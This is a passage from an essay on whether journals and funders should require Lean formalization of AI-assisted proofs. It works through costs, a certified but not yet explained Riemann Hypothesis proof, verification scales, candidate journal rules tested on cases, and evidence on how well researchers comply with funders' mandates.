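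A $200-a-month subscription is a minor expense for a well-funded department but a large one for a mathematician without a grant, particularly in a country where academic salaries are low. Authors in countries where a company doesn't sell its model can't buy it at all. Anthropic says that it and other AI companies have expanded free and discounted access for researchers. This helps, but the companies decide who receives it and for how long. In 2025, before models could do most of this work, Alper was already worried about the "corporatization of mathematics", which he thought the field had so far avoided. A formalization requirement would make this worry more concrete, because authors would have to use a product from the companies whose models had created much of the extra refereeing.

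Open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can run, can reduce the cost of formalization. In the tests by Arnal and colleagues, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 180 of the 341 tasks, about as many as Claude Fable 5 and at much lower cost, but far fewer than GPT-6 Astra's 281. The Swiss university EPFL hosts another open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, on eight high-end GPUs. *LeanFlow* (2026) reports a cost of 0.48 Swiss francs per million input tokens and 1.44 per million output tokens, while Claude Opus 5's list prices are $5 and $25. Universities that can't afford such hardware could share it, as they do other research equipment, and their authors would no longer depend on a company's discount. However, those authors would formalize a smaller share of their papers than authors with the best commercial models.

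### Libraries before requirements

Funders could remove much of the unfairness by paying for libraries and computing before anyone requires formalization. Libraries seem the better investment. Computing is likely to get cheaper as models improve, so a large purchase now would soon look expensive. A library's reviewed definitions keep their value, and they reduce the time people spend auditing, which cheaper models don't do.

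In Taylor's field, for example, his colleague David Muñoz-Lahoz used AI to put the core theory of Banach lattices into a library within two months, then taught others how to contribute. Nobody had required them to formalize anything. A funder could pay for similar work in other fields, starting with those whose papers most often need definitions that Mathlib lacks. It should heed the warning from Avigad and colleagues and pay for definitions that experts have reviewed and other people use, because an AI system can produce a million lines of Lean that no expert has reviewed and nobody else uses.

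Waiting for complete libraries would be a mistake, since no library will ever be complete and a requirement might encourage people to build what is missing. A journal could begin with fields where authors can already state most new theorems using reviewed definitions, and add others as their libraries grow. It could also offer to formalize papers for authors who can't afford to, at perhaps $1,000 each at per-token prices. If a journal publishes 100 papers a year, the rule covers half of them, and half of those need help, it would pay for 25 papers, or $25,000 a year. A large society could probably pay that, but a small journal run by volunteers would need a funder.

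## Is a checked proof that nobody can explain enough?

Even a journal that could pay for formalization would have to decide how much a certificate is worth to its readers. The last premise in the argument for requiring formalization is that certified correctness is what journals and funders should demand. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is the hardest test of this premise, because Lean accepted it before anyone could fully explain it.

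### The release of 20 November 2026

The Riemann Hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how far the prime numbers deviate from their average pattern. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof also covers the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, whose zeros determine the same deviation for primes that leave a given remainder, such as those one more than a multiple of 4.

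Alpöge released 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files and a four-page note, but no paper. According to Fukui, Alpöge explained in the note that he had not yet mastered the large body of mathematics around the argument. A written version existed, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*), and Alpöge thought it inappropriate to post something so unreadable.

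Alpöge did contribute to the proof, though. Torres cites reporting in Quanta Magazine that it took months of expert-guided work with Claude, whereas most results in OpenAI's October release came from a single prompt. Alpöge set out to adapt a method that Stepanov used for a simpler relative of the Riemann Hypothesis, and Claude proposed a decisive choice in the construction. Alpöge could explain the plan but not everything Claude did to carry it out.

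The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in a joint statement, which the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed. They applied four criteria that Buzzard had posted eight days earlier. A journal would have to run much the same checks. The formal statement needed little new scrutiny, because experts had already vetted it for Mathlib. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes separate checks at the University of Waterloo, where the independent checker nanoda checked all 1,484,729 declarations that the five main theorems depend on.

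Fukui reports that Andrew Sutherland, who had run many of the first checks, also connected the result to statements that do not involve zeros. One is an inequality due to Jeffrey Lagarias: for every positive whole number n, the divisors of n add up to at most H + e^H ln H, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For n = 6, the divisors add up to 12, and the right-hand side is about 12.8. Someone who distrusts Lean's definition of the zeta function can read this inequality instead.

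Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a much shorter proof of the same five theorems. It has a compact edition of 112,827 lines, about 76,000 of them code, and a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines. Six kernels accepted the compact edition the following day. The optimization papers that Bai and colleagues formalized took 270 lines of Lean per page. At that ratio, the two editions would correspond to very roughly 400 and 1,100 pages of ordinary mathematics. A team of specialists could read that much, but it would take a long time.

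### How much people can explain so far

*How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that turn the estimate into the theorem. The estimate concerns sums over primes such as

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y ln y + (1 + γ)y.

Here n runs over the whole numbers up to y, Λ(n) is ln p if n is a power of a prime p and 0 otherwise, and γ is about 0.577. The terms after the sum cancel its expected size, so G(y) measures how far the primes deviate from their average pattern.

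If the Riemann Hypothesis is true, G(y) never grows faster than the square root of y. A zero with real part 0.6 would instead make G(y) repeatedly reach about y^0.6. At y = 10²⁰, ignoring constants, these two sizes are 10¹⁰ and 10¹².

Alpöge and Claude proved that certain combinations of such sums stay below x^(½ + 9ε), where ε can be as small as one likes. For arbitrarily large Y, the bound holds for every x between Y and Y^(3/2). A zero to the right of the line ½ would eventually violate the bound, so none exists. Apart from the known exceptions at −2, −4 and so on, the zeros are symmetric about that line, so none can lie to the left either.

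The hard part is understanding why the bound holds. The proof uses a good deal of modern number theory and chains of about √x theta lifts, each of which turns a highly symmetrical function on one space into another on a different space. By 22 November, Rubinstein had written a 265-page working guide with the help of three AI tools. It derives the Riemann Hypothesis from the main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright.

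*The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a shorter derivation but also leaves out the arithmetic bound. So twelve days after the release, experts could explain why the estimate implies the Riemann Hypothesis, but no complete human account of why the estimate is true seems to have appeared. Three mathematicians have proposed an open online collaboration to write one.

### What the certificate is good for

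In a 1979 paper with Alan Perlis, DeMillo and Lipton argued that theorems gain credibility through a social process, and they opposed attempts to verify computer programs by formal proof. DeMillo and Lipton now write that a machine-checked proof nobody can read conveys a single bit of information, verified or not verified. They think it does not function as a proof at all.

William Thurston made a related argument in 1994, in reply to a proposal that mathematicians label speculative results separately from rigorous ones. He judged success by whether mathematics "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math".

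Knowing only that a theorem is true can still be valuable. Many results assume the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a primality test that is always correct if the hypothesis is true, and Eric Bach later showed that, under the same assumption, testing a number n takes about 2(ln n)² rounds, or about 106,000 for a 100-digit number. That guarantee no longer depends on an assumption, and nobody had to understand Alpöge's proof to remove it. The practical gain is small because another fast test with an unconditional guarantee has existed since 2002, but many conditional theorems have no such substitute.

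DeMillo and Lipton anticipate this reply, saying that nobody systematically goes through the literature removing the "if", and that interesting conditional work stays interesting whether or not the condition is true. That is a fair point about ideas, but it doesn't help someone who wants to rely on the conclusion. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, says that what matters to him is the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science and civilization. A certificate provides much of that consistency and reliability.

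Their objection is stronger for results just beyond the certified theorem. Emil Artin's conjecture implies that for infinitely many primes p, the decimal expansion of 1/p repeats in a block of p − 1 digits, the longest possible, as 1/7 = 0.142857… does. In 1967 Christopher Hooley proved the conjecture assuming the Riemann Hypothesis for certain Dedekind zeta functions, which Alpöge's five theorems do not cover. Extending the proof to those functions requires someone who understands how it works, and the certificate does not help with that.

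Fukui accepts this and calls the gap between what mathematicians have certified and what they understand an "understanding debt". He argues that mathematicians owe this debt because methods spread only through people who understand them, not because the theorem is in doubt. On this view, correctness and understanding are separate tasks, and only correctness must be checked before a proof is accepted, which a proof assistant's kernel can do.

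The separation seems right, but the claim about minds may already be out of date. Sernau's team and Claude rewrote the proof in five days, before anyone had published a full explanation of it, so AI systems can evidently help rework an argument that people don't yet fully understand. If they can also extend it to new problems, human understanding will matter less for proving further theorems, though it will still matter to anyone who, like Thurston, thinks understanding is the purpose of mathematics.

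### Tao's norm

Terence Tao's essay *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) is based on his public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026. Tao starts from the goal of solving as many open problems as possible and repeatedly finds it inadequate. Solutions can be wrong, so someone must verify them. A verified solution may be incomprehensible, so someone must explain it. Other mathematicians must then digest and accept it, and eventually work it into the field's standard theory.

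Tao argues that mathematicians used to be able to reward the solution to a hard problem and get other things they wanted as well, because whoever solved it usually developed a technique, trained students in it and wrote it up. An AI system can supply the solution without the rest. He therefore suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can show that they can give a clear, correct and properly attributed expert-level talk on it. He would regard a proof that nobody can properly explain as "incomplete", even after a proof assistant's kernel has accepted it.

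The essay suggests that by "incomplete" Tao means the work is unfinished as a contribution to mathematics. His reaction to the release fits this. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) lists three results announced that day in order of how "digested" they were, and puts this one last. If "incomplete" meant that the theorem was still in doubt, the claim would be hard to defend, since the evidence for the Riemann Hypothesis is now better than for most refereed theorems, and an explanation would add little to it.

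Alpöge's proof would not yet pass the test of an expert-level talk. He has in effect accepted this, since he released the Lean files without submitting a paper and intends to write up the argument once he understands it better. The delay does little harm to other mathematicians, because they can already use the theorem.

### Who answers for the proof?

On the day of the release, the Association for Human Mathematics objected that no human could reasonably claim to be responsible for the document, or even to understand it, and that no mathematician could confirm "with full certainty" that the proof was correct (AHM, 2026). The last claim became weaker a day later, when the proof was certified. It also applies to refereed proofs, since nobody can be fully certain that they are correct.

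The complaint about responsibility is stronger. Readers used to need a responsible author partly because the author's care was evidence that the proof was right. That reason has mostly gone, because anyone with a large enough computer can now repeat the checks on Alpöge's files. But a kernel does not record whose ideas a proof uses, and the Riemann proof draws on decades of work by other people. Rubinstein has begun to address this with a census of the published results that the Lean files rely on, but a formalization requirement alone would not have called for one.

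AHM also worries about the power of AI companies, which it says control the machines on which such research depends and use famous problems as publicity. AHM's *Statements* (2026) had already described OpenAI's October release as a demonstration of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. Machine-checked proofs would not answer this objection, even if all of them were correct. Requiring them could make the problem worse, because the companies can formalize proofs far more easily than most mathematicians can.

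Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, told *The New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a post on a number theory blog, disagrees and asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash. The post compares the release to finding a book in an infinite library and taking it off the shelf, so that everyone can now try to read it. (A footnote concedes that this gives Alpöge too little credit for agency.)

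Persiflage seems right about the release. Withholding the files would not have helped anyone understand the proof sooner, and the guides by Rubinstein and Holtz exist because Alpöge shared the files. Conrad's complaint would be more convincing against a journal that published them as a finished paper.

### Three other results

Three other AI-generated proofs from 2026 help to separate correctness from understanding.

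In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Mathematicians could explain it to one another in the usual way.

On 8 September, OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water move. The Millennium Prize problem is whether their solutions always stay smooth. According to *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026), the result is that a singularity can develop in finite time in three dimensions with a smooth external force. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* reports that some ten thousand software agents produced the proof in 88 hours. The proof consists of 166 pages of text and 616,000 lines of Lean. When that essay was written soon afterwards, nobody had publicly claimed to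 have read the full text.

The Lean proof also does not correspond to the written one, according to Torres's summary of a finding by Bastounis and colleagues. A mathematician who works through the 166 pages may therefore be studying an argument that nobody has checked. The Riemann proof at least has no unchecked paper that a reader could mistake for the certified argument.

One person can sometimes explain an argument to another even when it was developed with heavy use of AI and has a formal proof. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released related results on fluid equations, with considerable AI input and a Lean formalization. Tao (2026) wrote on Mastodon that Buckmaster had explained some of the key ideas to him over the phone. The construction repeatedly adds small, rapidly varying corrections to a solution. The slowly varying parts amplify each correction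 until it dominates, by the time the next one is added.

In October Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a refutation of two standard assumptions in computer science. One is that deciding whether three numbers in a list of n add up to zero takes about n² steps. The other is that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places takes about n³ steps. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it.

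| Result | Main evidence that it is correct | Can people explain it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit distance disproof (May) | Nine outside mathematicians checked it | Yes |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof (September) | 616,000 lines of Lean | Not in full, and the text does not match the Lean proof |
| 3SUM and shortest paths (October) | Two experts reworked the proof | Yes |
| Riemann Hypothesis (November) | 17.4 million lines of Lean, later 112,827 | The outline, but not yet the central estimate |

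### Is formalization sufficient for publication?

The Riemann proof is the best possible candidate for publication based on a certificate alone. Nobody doubts that the theorem matters, experts had vetted the statement in advance, and the checking was exceptionally thorough. But it is hard to see what a journal would print, since the files and the certification are already public and other mathematicians can already cite the theorem. The proof still lacks an explanation that referees have tested and found clear, and a journal could add one.

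So even for a theorem this famous, formalization is not enough for an ordinary journal article. The case for accepting formalization alone is weaker for a less famous theorem, because an editor would also need someone to judge whether the result was new and interesting.

A funder might reasonably decide differently. If it wants to know whether an algorithm is safe to use, a certified answer may be all it needs. A grant for number theory research normally has wider aims, such as new methods and trained people, and a certificate is weak evidence that a project has achieved them.

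### Is formalization necessary when experts understand the proof?

The unit distance and shortest-paths results suggest that a checked proof nobody can explain is not enough. Two experts who can strengthen a theorem have shown that they understand its proof, and they are unlikely to have overlooked a fatal gap. They also know which mistakes would matter. An arithmetic slip might change 1.9992 to 1.9995 without affecting the conclusion, but a proof assistant's kernel would reject the proof whether or not the mistake mattered.

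But experts can also be confident and wrong. According to Fukui, the Italian school of algebraic geometry produced celebrated work between the 1880s and the 1930s that relied on foundations later mathematicians judged unsound, and some of its claims were false. Voevodsky found a mistake in a key lemma of one of his own major papers years after it was published.

An author's understanding of a proof does little to settle whether it is correct. In a more recent example, on the day of the Riemann release, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several people had used AI models to find apparent problems in it. Persiflage cautions that ChatGPT often raises serious objections to errors that are easy to fix, so these reports do not show that the proof fails. Masullo can presumably explain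 his argument, but mathematicians still don't know whether it is correct.

An author's understanding is therefore a poor substitute for a formal proof, but independent reconstruction by several experts is a good one. The clearest example is Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture. Fukui recounts that Perelman posted three preprints in 2002 and 2003 and never submitted them to a journal. Mathematicians accepted the proof after teams wrote long accounts that checked the argument and filled in details.

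That took years of work by leading experts on one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Few AI-assisted papers will get nine outside readers, or even two authors able to rework the proof. Most will have an author and one referee who can spare a day. Papers studied as closely as the famous ones don't need formalization, but they are weak evidence about the papers a requirement would mainly affect.

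### Would a requirement crowd out explanation?

*The Wandering Must Continue* warns that administrators and funders may conclude that they no longer need to pay for human comprehension because machines can generate and verify theorems. Requiring machine-checked proofs would encourage that conclusion if institutions measured research by the number of certified theorems. A department can count these without knowing any mathematics, but it needs an expert to judge an explanation.

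Journals could also lose clear exposition. Authors write clearly partly because a referee who cannot follow a step will ask about it. Once a proof checker has accepted the proof, the author has less reason to explain that step and the referee has less reason to read it. Tao argues that readers learn where to slow down from the places where a human author visibly struggled. He learned how Jean Bourgain thought by working through Bourgain's difficult papers. An AI-written paper can make routine and difficult steps look equally easy, and a formal proof does not correct that.

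The Riemann case gives some reason for optimism. Rubinstein posted a first guide of 164 pages a day after the release. Because he and others knew the theorem was true, they did not have to spend months looking for a mistake that might make the effort worthless. A formal proof also makes simplification safer. Sernau's team could shrink the files by more than 99% and confirm by machine that what remained still proved the theorem. People writing an explanation can also divide up the work, because Lean can check that the pieces fit together before anyone has explained all of them.

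A routine theorem will not attract this much effort, so for ordinary papers the effect probably depends on how editors use the time they save. If a referee no longer has to check every step, an editor can ask for a report on whether the paper explains its main idea. If the editor accepts the certificate in place of that report, more of the published papers will be correct but fewer will be readable. No general journal has tried either policy, so there are no data on which outcome is more likely.

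Critics of unexplained proofs have converged on a simple way to protect explanation. DeMillo and Lipton challenge AI companies to choose one theorem, submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and send someone who can explain the result and answer questions from the floor. This is very close to Tao's test, and it would also make the producer do more of the work. OpenAI would have needed more than nine working weeks just to give a one-hour talk on each of the 372 problems in its October release, and much longer to find speakers who understood the proofs well enough.

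## Forms a requirement could take, tested on cases

A journal that wanted machine-checked proofs would have to decide which papers need one and what happens when an author can't supply one. These five designs cover most of the options.

| Design | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| (a) Blanket rule | Authors must formalize every paper in which an AI system helped with the mathematics |
| (b) Vouching rule | Authors must formalize a paper only if no author or independent expert will vouch for every step |
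| (c) Graded rule | Every paper states how thoroughly someone has verified its proofs, and the journal sets a minimum |
| (d) Fast lane | Formalization is optional, and papers that have it get quicker review |
| (e) Editor's request | An editor may ask for formalization when a proof is very long or claims to settle a famous problem |

In each design, "formalize" means supplying a machine-checked proof of every main theorem, with a challenge file that a person compares with the paper. Referees still judge whether the result is new, interesting and well explained.

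Boldt's proposal comes closest to the blanket rule, but it covers only results obtained from language models. AGMAI's advice to AI companies has the same structure as the vouching rule. No journal is known to offer a fast lane.

### A scale for verification

The graded rule needs a scale. In *From Formulation to Articulation*, Chao Tian and Krishna Narayanan propose one for the reasoning in a paper.

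| Level | Who has checked the essential reasoning |
| --- | --- |
| A-0 | Nobody has checked all of it, and neither has a proof assistant |
| A-1 | The authors or their collaborators |
| A-2 | A qualified expert who took no part in producing the proof |
| A-3 | A proof assistant |

A-1 requires that somebody has done the checking, so accepting responsibility for a paper is not enough. A separate scale, N-0 to N-3, covers calculations that the proof depends on. At N-2 the calculation uses exact arithmetic or another rigorous method, and at N-3 someone has also repeated it independently or built it into a formal proof. The scales are separate because even a perfect calculation doesn't prove the theorem if the argument connecting them is wrong.

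Tian and Narayanan graded 24 recent AI-assisted results in information theory. Seven reached A-3, six were at A-1, one was at A-1 or A-2, and one was at A-0. They could not grade the other nine because they couldn't tell from the public accounts who had checked the reasoning. The sample is illustrative, but it suggests that a graded rule would help mainly by making authors say what they had checked.

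The result at A-0 estimates the capacity of a communication channel that randomly deletes bits. AI agents developed the argument and audited one another, and the author, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, wrote that he did not fully understand the proof. The proof's calculations are rigorous enough for N-2, so a reader who saw only the certificates might think the theorem was better established than it is.

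The scale's one serious gap is that a proof can reach A-3 without anyone having compared the formal statement with the paper. An A-3 proof of the wrong statement is worth less than an A-2 proof of the right one. Tian and Narayanan acknowledge that the scale has no level for checking the statement against the paper. A journal could fill the gap by asking authors to name the person who did this check.

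### A counterexample anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps defined by polynomials. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. Wherever the determinant is nonzero, the map can be undone near that point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map undoes the whole map.

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample in three dimensions. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes it out in full. With the variables renamed, it is:

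```
F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),
               y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),
               2x − 3x²y − x³z )
```

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but F sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). F therefore has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point back to three. Anyone can check the three points with school arithmetic. At the second point, for example, xy = −3/2 and the first coordinate is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. A computer algebra program can confirm the determinant almost instantly.

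The counterexample was much harder to find than to check. The determinant could have had 1,329 non-constant coefficients, and all of them vanish, but a typical polynomial of this degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, wanted to know how someone could have found a counterexample without AI. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) gives a route that uses only elementary mathematics.

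The blanket rule would require a Lean proof of this result. This would be a minor burden. Somebody seems to have written a Lean proof quickly, since *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) already cites a proposed code contribution called "add Jacobian disproof". But a short exact calculation can check the result in a few minutes, and a Lean proof adds very little to that, so a sensible rule would accept the calculation instead.

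That exemption should apply to individual theorems, not whole papers. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, used Claude Fable 5 to help with the proofs and the writing. The paper works out five explicit maps, and exact rational arithmetic confirms their identities. It also proves that certain higher-dimensional examples are inequivalent, and to check that, a reader has to follow an argument.

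### One AI-proved lemma in a human paper

Polona Durcik, Marco Fraccaroli and Joris Roos, one of the teams in Tian and Narayanan's sample, proved a theorem about noisy communication channels. They reduced it to an inequality in three real numbers, and GPT models contributed much of the inequality's proof in long discussions with them. The mathematicians wrote the paper and the Lean theorem statements, and OpenAI's Codex produced the formal proofs under their supervision.

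This is an excellent way to use AI, but a journal shouldn't assume that every author can do the same. The blanket rule would require formalizing the whole paper. If the human part uses concepts that Mathlib lacks, that could take far longer than formalizing one inequality. A narrower rule would cover only the lemma and leave the authors to vouch for how they use it.

The vouching rule handles this case best if it requires that, for each step, either a person vouches for it or a kernel has checked it. The authors could then read the AI-written lemma carefully or formalize just that lemma. Tian and Narayanan's scale supports this approach, because a human proof that relies on an unchecked AI-generated lemma does not reach A-1.

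### A 300-page AI proof

The nearest real example is about a third as long. Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026), in *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, present roughly 100 pages of AI-generated proofs about Banach spaces (spaces with a notion of length, usually infinite-dimensional). The proofs solve five problems that mathematicians had chosen for their difficulty, and the longest takes about 50 pages. The Acuavivas read the proofs, fixed some minor mistakes and took responsibility for the result, but they did not formalize any of the proofs.

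Now suppose the proof has 300 pages and Mathlib lacks most of the definitions it needs. At the 270 lines a page that Bai and colleagues needed for optimization papers, the Lean version would have about 80,000 lines, plus a new library of definitions. Current AI systems might well fail to produce it. In that case, the blanket rule would keep the paper out of the journal even if the authors had checked every page as carefully as the Acuavivas did.

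Under the vouching rule, the paper could go to referees if someone had read all of it. If nobody had, the authors would have to formalize it or wait until someone had read it. That seems right, since a journal loses little by waiting for a paper that no one has read.

An editor could also ask for a partial formalization. AGMAI allows a proof to assume standard results from the literature, which would save most of the work on the library. But First Proof's referees found AI-written proofs that cite a paper for a theorem that isn't in it. A partial formalization would miss this mistake, so a person would have to look up every assumed result.

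### An outsider's claim on a famous problem

In a 3 × 3 magic square, every row, column and diagonal has the same sum. Nobody knows whether the nine entries can all be different square numbers. A journal returned Fukui's claimed sixty-page proof that they cannot, with a reviewer's advice to formalize it.

Fukui had never written any Lean but took the advice. The argument was an induction on k, the number of different primes that divide the entries and leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. Lean accepted the cases up to k = 2 but not the general step. The manuscript had shown that certain expressions were not squares of polynomials, but the proof needed their values never to be square numbers. The first does not imply the second. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of any polynomial, but it equals 1, a square number, when t = 0.

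Fukui, rather than Lean, found the mistake. Formalizing the last step required writing down exactly what it assumed, and Fukui then saw that the manuscript never proved the assumption. Lean did confirm that the theorem follows if the assumption is true, so anyone who wants to continue the work can start from one precise claim instead of reading sixty pages.

This is the strongest case for the editor's request. It also shows a weakness in the vouching rule, because Fukui believed the proof and would presumably have vouched for every step. Under the graded rule, Fukui could have claimed A-1 just as sincerely. For famous problems, a journal should therefore accept only an independent expert's word in place of a formal proof. Few experts will agree to search for the mistake, so most authors who claim to solve such problems would have to formalize.

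Editors might use such requests mainly to turn away people they had never heard of. Fukui admits that the reviewer's advice could easily look like a polite rejection, and describes it as a forecast based on earlier submissions, because the reviewer had not looked for the error. A journal could reduce this unfairness by publishing a list of problems in advance and asking everyone who claims to solve one for a formal proof. Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures would be a good start, since it already includes the magic-square problem and would supply the formal statement.

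### A formal proof without a paper

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would satisfy any formalization requirement, but there is no paper for a journal to publish. The fast lane wouldn't help, because there is no paper to review more quickly.

Fukui suggests instead a public registry of open problems, where anyone could submit a machine-checked proof of a statement fixed in a challenge file. A prize committee could agree on the statement before anyone solved the problem. This would work well for famous problems that existing libraries can express, though Fukui notes that most mathematics is not like that.

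ProofAtlas, a website for mathematics produced by AI agents, already gives some entries helpful status labels. One entry, a manuscript with a complete Lean package for Sendov's conjecture (which concerns the distance between a polynomial's zeros and its critical points), is labeled "Lean formalization checked · acceptance review open", so readers can see that people have not finished judging it.

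The table collects the outcomes.

| Case | Blanket rule | Vouching rule | Graded rule | Fast lane | Editor's request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jacobian counterexample | Lean proof required, with little benefit | Any competent reader can vouch | At least A-1, with N-2 for the calculation | An easy Lean proof earns quick review | Famous problem, but a calculation should be enough |
| Human paper with one AI-proved lemma | Whole paper, unless the rule is narrower | Authors check or formalize the lemma | A-1 if they checked it, otherwise A-0 | Ordinary review unless they formalize the paper | Probably no request |
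| 300-page AI proof, little in Mathlib | Probably blocked for now | Refereed if someone has read it all | A-1 if the authors have read it all, otherwise A-0 | Ordinary review | Perhaps a partial formalization |
| Outsider's magic-square proof | Applies only if AI helped with the mathematics | Author vouches in good faith and the gap remains | Author wrongly claims A-1 | Author has a strong incentive to formalize | Formalization exposes the gap |
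| Formal proof without a paper | Satisfied, but nothing to print | Satisfied, but nothing to print | A-3, but nothing to print | Nothing to review quickly | Satisfied, but nothing to print |

The blanket rule does worst on these cases. It adds work where a short calculation is enough, blocks a long proof even if people have read it carefully, and could miss the outsider. The vouching rule works well for the first three cases, and a journal could combine it with an editor's request to cover its weakness on famous problems.

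### Compliance and papers already on arXiv

| Design | Who checks compliance | How authors could satisfy the letter and miss the purpose | Papers already on arXiv |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blanket rule | An editor decides whether AI helped, then a technical editor runs the checks | Deny using AI, or formalize a corollary | Authors must reconstruct what an AI system did months ago |
| Vouching rule | An editor questions the person who vouched about a chosen step | Sign without reading, or find a friend who will | Authors sign when they submit to the journal |
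| Graded rule | A referee compares the stated level with the evidence | Claim A-1 after a quick reading | Authors can add a level in a new version |
| Fast lane | A technical editor runs the checks and a person compares the statements | Submit many correct theorems that nobody wants | No change |
| Editor's request | The editor who made the request | Withdraw the paper and try another journal | An editor can ask whatever the posting date |

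The fast lane may be the easiest form to abuse, even though it is optional. Dolores-Cuenca (2026), in *A new type of paper mill*, imagines a group that trains an algorithm to generate important-looking questions and gives them to others to solve. Even if they solved only a small percentage, the group would have a steady supply of papers. Unlike existing paper mills, which sell fake research, this one could sell true, formally proved theorems, and a kernel would accept them all. A journal would have to ask for a quick opinion on a paper's importance before letting it into the fast lane, and probably limit how many papers each author could submit.

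It is also unclear how much time a fast lane would save. Goldman (2026), in *Do We Still Need Mathematical Journals?*, quotes median times from submission to acceptance of 12.2 months at *Advances in Mathematics* and 16.4 months at *Algebra & Number Theory*. The refereeing itself takes only hours, but Goldman says many referees leave a paper untouched for months or years before starting. Removing a few hours of checking would not shorten that wait much. Formalized papers would move faster mainly by going ahead of other papers, and this advantage would shrink as more authors used the lane.

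None of these journal rules would apply to papers that stay on arXiv, which Craven describes as the main way mathematicians now distribute results. He reports that monthly mathematics submissions there rose from 4,040 in January 2026 to 6,307 in August. Hahnel (2026) reports in *What's so wrong with everyone and anyone publishing "research"?* that on 1 October arXiv limited everyone to two new submissions a month as a stopgap. Hahnel would rather let anyone publish but make the status of each contribution visible wherever it appears. A verification level could show that status for preprints, but arXiv would have to display it and someone would have to correct false claims.

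Authors can post a preprint first, so a journal rule need not delay the announcement of a result, which matters to people worried about losing priority. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Harlev (2026) describes spending three weeks with an adviser improving an AI-assisted proof in queueing theory and growing anxious that someone else would publish first. Harlev wants journals, especially small ones that can act quickly, to change their reviewing rules without waiting for the whole discipline to agree. The editor's request would suit a trial at such a journal, because it needs no definition of AI use and affects only a few papers.

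### What funders could require or pay for

A funder could require grantees to provide machine-checked proofs of any AI-assisted theorems their projects produce. It could instead let grantees budget for formalization without requiring it. Or it could pay for shared libraries of formalized mathematics, which would also help mathematicians without grants.

Open-access rules, which require researchers to make their papers free to read, give some idea of what requiring machine-checked proofs would achieve. In 2005 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asked grantees to deposit their papers in a public archive, and they deposited fewer than 5% of eligible papers. The NIH made deposit compulsory in 2008, and compliance had reached about 75% by 2012. The following year it began delaying grant payments when papers were missing, and compliance rose above 80%.

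Larivière and Sugimoto (2018), in *Do authors comply when funders enforce open access to research?*, studied more than a million papers from twelve funders. About two-thirds were free to read. The share was around 90% for the NIH and the Wellcome Trust, which both had an archive and withheld money for noncompliance, but only 23% for Canada's social science and humanities funder. Differences between disciplines may explain part of that gap. Still, it seems that asking achieves little and that a condition works much better when researchers have somewhere to deposit their work and could lose funding if they don't.

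A funder's requirement might produce promises that are not kept, as journals' data-sharing rules have. In *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement* (2022), Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak asked for the data behind 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors had said they would share it. Only 122, or about 7%, did so. These authors were following journals' rules, but a funder would have the same problem, because it is much easier to check that a paper contains a promise than to check that usable data exist.

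A funder can run a kernel automatically to check a proof, but a person has to do the harder job of reading the formal statement. A funder that only counted accepted Lean files would probably get plenty of them, including some that proved less than the paper claimed. A funder also loses its main sanction when a grant ends, which is when many grantees would be finishing their formalizations.

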